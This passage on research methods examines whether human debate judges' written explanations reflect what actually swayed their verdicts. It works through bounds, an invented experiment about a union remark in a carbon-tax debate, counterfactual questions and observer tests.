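Liu and colleagues' interval for the effect is wide, running from about 6 to 28 points when doubled to match the 17.2-point difference. If only about 6 percent of judges had been moved, all of them could have been among the 6.7 percent who alluded to a bias, and the first limit would exclude nothing. The lower limit would rise from 24 to about 71 percent, and further after allowing for the small number of judges it is based on.

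The calculation also treats the judges who wrote explanations as typical of all the judges, though a third left the box empty. Among those who explained, 62 percent sided with the device, which suggests that at least 23 percent followed it, if each side used the device in about half of the debates they read. The same calculation gives about 5 percent for the other judges. But judges decided whether to write after giving their verdict, and those who felt persuaded may have had more to say, so the two figures are not reliable estimates of the effect in each group. The mention rate might also have been different if everyone had been required to explain.

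The limit also depends on which codes researchers count. If they also count the 19 judges who named a flaw in the reasoning, 17 of the 32 judges in the combined group sided with the device, and the limit doubles to about 51 percent. The coders often disagreed about these codes before they met, so the limit depends partly on how they settled those disagreements.

None of the 46 coded explanations from plain debates alluded directly to a bias. This suggests that judges rarely do so when nobody has planted a device, but with so few explanations the true rate could still be about 6 percent. At that rate, judges might have made nearly all the allusions in the manipulated debates even without a planted device.

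#### A limit for a group cue

Sommers and Norton's experiment on removing jurors varied a group cue, the juror's race. According to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, participants removed the juror familiar with police misconduct 77 percent of the time when he was Black and 53 percent when he was White. So changing which juror was Black must have changed the choice of at least 24 percent of participants.

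Since 96 percent gave one of the two race-neutral facts as their most important reason, at most 4 percent could have given race. Even if all of those were among the 24 percent whose choice depended on race, they would make up only about 17 percent of that group. So, ignoring sampling error, at least five in six of the group gave some other main reason, though some may have mentioned race as a lesser one. This 17 percent limit is lower than the one for the detective stories, but it would be a poor guide to party or union loyalty.

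### A full experiment with 400 judges

A researcher could measure both influence and mentions by recruiting 400 members of Ruth's union to judge the carbon tax debate. The numbers below are invented. A random half read the transcript with the remark that their union opposes the tax, and the others read it without the remark. After the verdict, every judge must explain her choice. Coders who do not know which version she read record whether she mentions the union at all.

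| | With the remark (200) | Without the remark (200) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose B | 130 (65%) | 90 (45%) | 20 points (10 to 30) |
| Mentioned the union | 15 (7.5%) | 4 (2%) | 5.5 points (1 to 10) |

The remark moved at least 20 percent of the judges who read it towards B, or about 40 of 200. It also raised the mention rate by 5.5 points, but that is an effect on what judges write. A researcher who took 5.5 percent as the share of judges it influenced would underestimate that share by a factor of almost four.

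Of the 15 judges who read the remark and mentioned the union, suppose 12 chose B. The limit on the share of moved judges who mentioned it is

$$\frac{\text{share who mentioned it and chose B}}{\text{effect of the remark on verdicts}} = \frac{12/200}{0.20} = 30\%.$$

Allowing for sampling error in both the numerator and the denominator gives a 95 percent interval from about 13 to 62 percent. Even at 62 percent, more than a third of the judges whom the remark moved to B did not mention the union.

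To estimate the share rather than a limit on it, the researcher must make an assumption about false mentions. Suppose the remark moved exactly 40 judges, all towards B. If the other 160 mentioned the union at the 2 percent rate of judges who never saw the remark, they account for about 3 of the 15 mentions. The remaining 12 mentions came from the 40 moved judges, so $s$ is about 30 percent.

The 70 judges who read the remark and still chose A provide a second estimate of false mentions. The remark can't have moved them to B, yet 3 of them, or 4 percent, mentioned the union. At that rate, the 160 unmoved judges account for about 7 mentions, which leaves 8 for the moved judges and an $s$ of about 20 percent. An advantage of this estimate is that it uses judges who saw the remark. But judges who chose A may mention the union less than unmoved judges who chose B, because the latter can cite it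 to support their choice.

#### Asking what they would have chosen

On a later page, the researcher could ask the judges who read the remark which side they would have chosen if nobody had mentioned the union. The other half would read the remark then and say which side they would have chosen if the debate had included it. Graham and Coppock call this combination of an experiment and a question the randomized counterfactual format.

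Its advantage is that researchers can check the answers. Suppose 122 of the 200 judges who read the remark, or 61 percent, say they would have chosen B without it. Among judges who didn't see the remark, 45 percent chose B. The gap is 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 26, so at least some of the judges must be wrong about what they would have chosen. Their answers imply that the remark moved a net 4 percent of them towards B, but the actual figure is about 20 percent.

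In Graham and Coppock's experiments, the counterfactual format was inaccurate, but much less so than asking people directly whether something had changed their opinion. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, a note correcting some of the paper's figures, reports that the direct question gave an effect in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, compared with 3 of 20 for the counterfactual format. In the Cornish example, people's guesses implied that the accusation had lowered his support by 0.5 points among Democrats and 1.1 among Republicans. Both figures were wrong, but people were right that he had lost more support among Republicans.

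#### Asking observers to guess the reasons

The observer test that psychologists used to study introspection can show whether judges' explanations contain anything an outsider could not have worked out. The researcher recruits 200 other union members as observers and matches each to one judge who read the remark. Each observer reads the same transcript, learns the verdict, and writes the explanation she thinks the judge gave. She earns more if her explanation receives the same codes as the judge's.

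Suppose observers mention the union in 40 of the 200 guesses, or 20 percent. This rate happens to equal the remark's effect on verdicts and is far above the judges' own mention rate of 7.5 percent. But observers may simply believe that union members follow their union, in which case they might mention the union just as often in a debate where the remark had no effect.

The researcher should therefore also check whether observers mention the union for the same judges who mentioned it themselves. If observers mention it for 3 of the 15 judges who did and for 37 of the 185 who did not, the rate is 20 percent in both groups. The observers could not tell which judges would mention it, so a judge's mention contains information that the transcript and verdict do not. The comparison is weak with only 15 judges, because 3 in 15 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

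The information in coded reasons may not be about influence. A judge who mentions the union may have inferred its effect rather than noticed it, or she may just be more talkative than other judges.

#### Testing the mentions on a second debate

Morris and colleagues could check each person's report against 100 choices. A debate judge gives only one verdict, but a researcher could have the same judges read a second debate on another subject, such as water rights, and again choose at random who learns the union's view. If learning that view moved verdicts by 40 points among judges who had mentioned the union the first time and by 15 points among the others, the earlier mentions would have identified the judges more open to the union's influence.

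Because judges explain the first verdict before anyone assigns the second transcript, the comparison within each group is still a proper experiment. But it would have to be much larger, because at a mention rate of 7.5 percent, about 2,700 judges would have to read the first remark to get 200 who mention the union. With 100 of them in each half of the second experiment, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. A judge who has written about her union may also pay more attention to it in the second debate, so researchers should leave some time between the two.

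### What different results would mean

The experiment could produce several combinations of results.

| Effect on verdicts | Mentions of the union | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Hardly rise | Most influenced judges do not report the influence |
| Clear | Rise by about as much as verdicts shift | Judges may be reporting accurately, but those who mention the union need not be the ones it moved |
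| None detected | Rise | Some judges mention the union without having been influenced, unless the remark moved similar numbers in opposite directions |
| None detected | Do not rise | The remark may have had little influence, and the interval around the effect shows how much could have been missed |
| Clear | Hardly rise, but more judges cite driving costs | The remark changed which substantive reasons judges give |

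In the invented experiment the result is closest to the first row. Mentions rose, but by much less than the shift in verdicts.

Judges' explanations can be inaccurate even when verdicts and mentions rise together. Suppose the remark moves 20 percent of judges to B, and 20 percent mention the union. These could be the same judges, or the remark could have moved one group that didn't mention it, while a separate group that would have chosen B anyway cited the union as further support. If all those who mention it chose B, the limit is 100 percent, which excludes nothing. The second debate would help tell these possibilities apart.

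Failing to detect an effect on verdicts also does not show that the remark had none. With 200 judges in each half, the margin of error is about 10 points. If the estimated effect is 2 points, the remark could still have moved a net 12 percent of judges to B, and more than 12 percent if it also drove others away from B.

### What the explanations add to the verdicts

In this experiment, researchers can tell from the verdicts alone that the remark had an effect and how large it was. The judges' explanations can help them work out how the remark had that effect and which experiment to run next.

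Coded reasons can reveal influences that partly cancel out. If several judges who chose A wrote that they were tired of the union opposing every new tax, the remark about the union in the debate may have moved some judges to A while moving more to B. Researchers could then ask new judges before the debate how much they trust the union, and test whether the remark has opposite effects on judges who trust the union and those who don't.

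The explanations can also suggest which argument the remark made more convincing. Suppose 80 of the 200 judges who did not read the remark cite driving costs, compared with 110 of the 200 who did. That is a rise of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The remark was not about costs. It may have made the cost argument more convincing, as it did for Nora, or judges may have chosen B because of the union and then looked for a reason they could write down.

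To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could cut the argument about driving costs from half the transcripts and vary the remark as before. If the remark works by making that argument more convincing, it should have much less effect when the argument is missing. If it has the same effect, judges are probably following the union and citing costs because they happened to come up in the debate. Researchers could decide between the two from the verdicts alone, but without the judges' explanations they might have had no reason to cut that argument.
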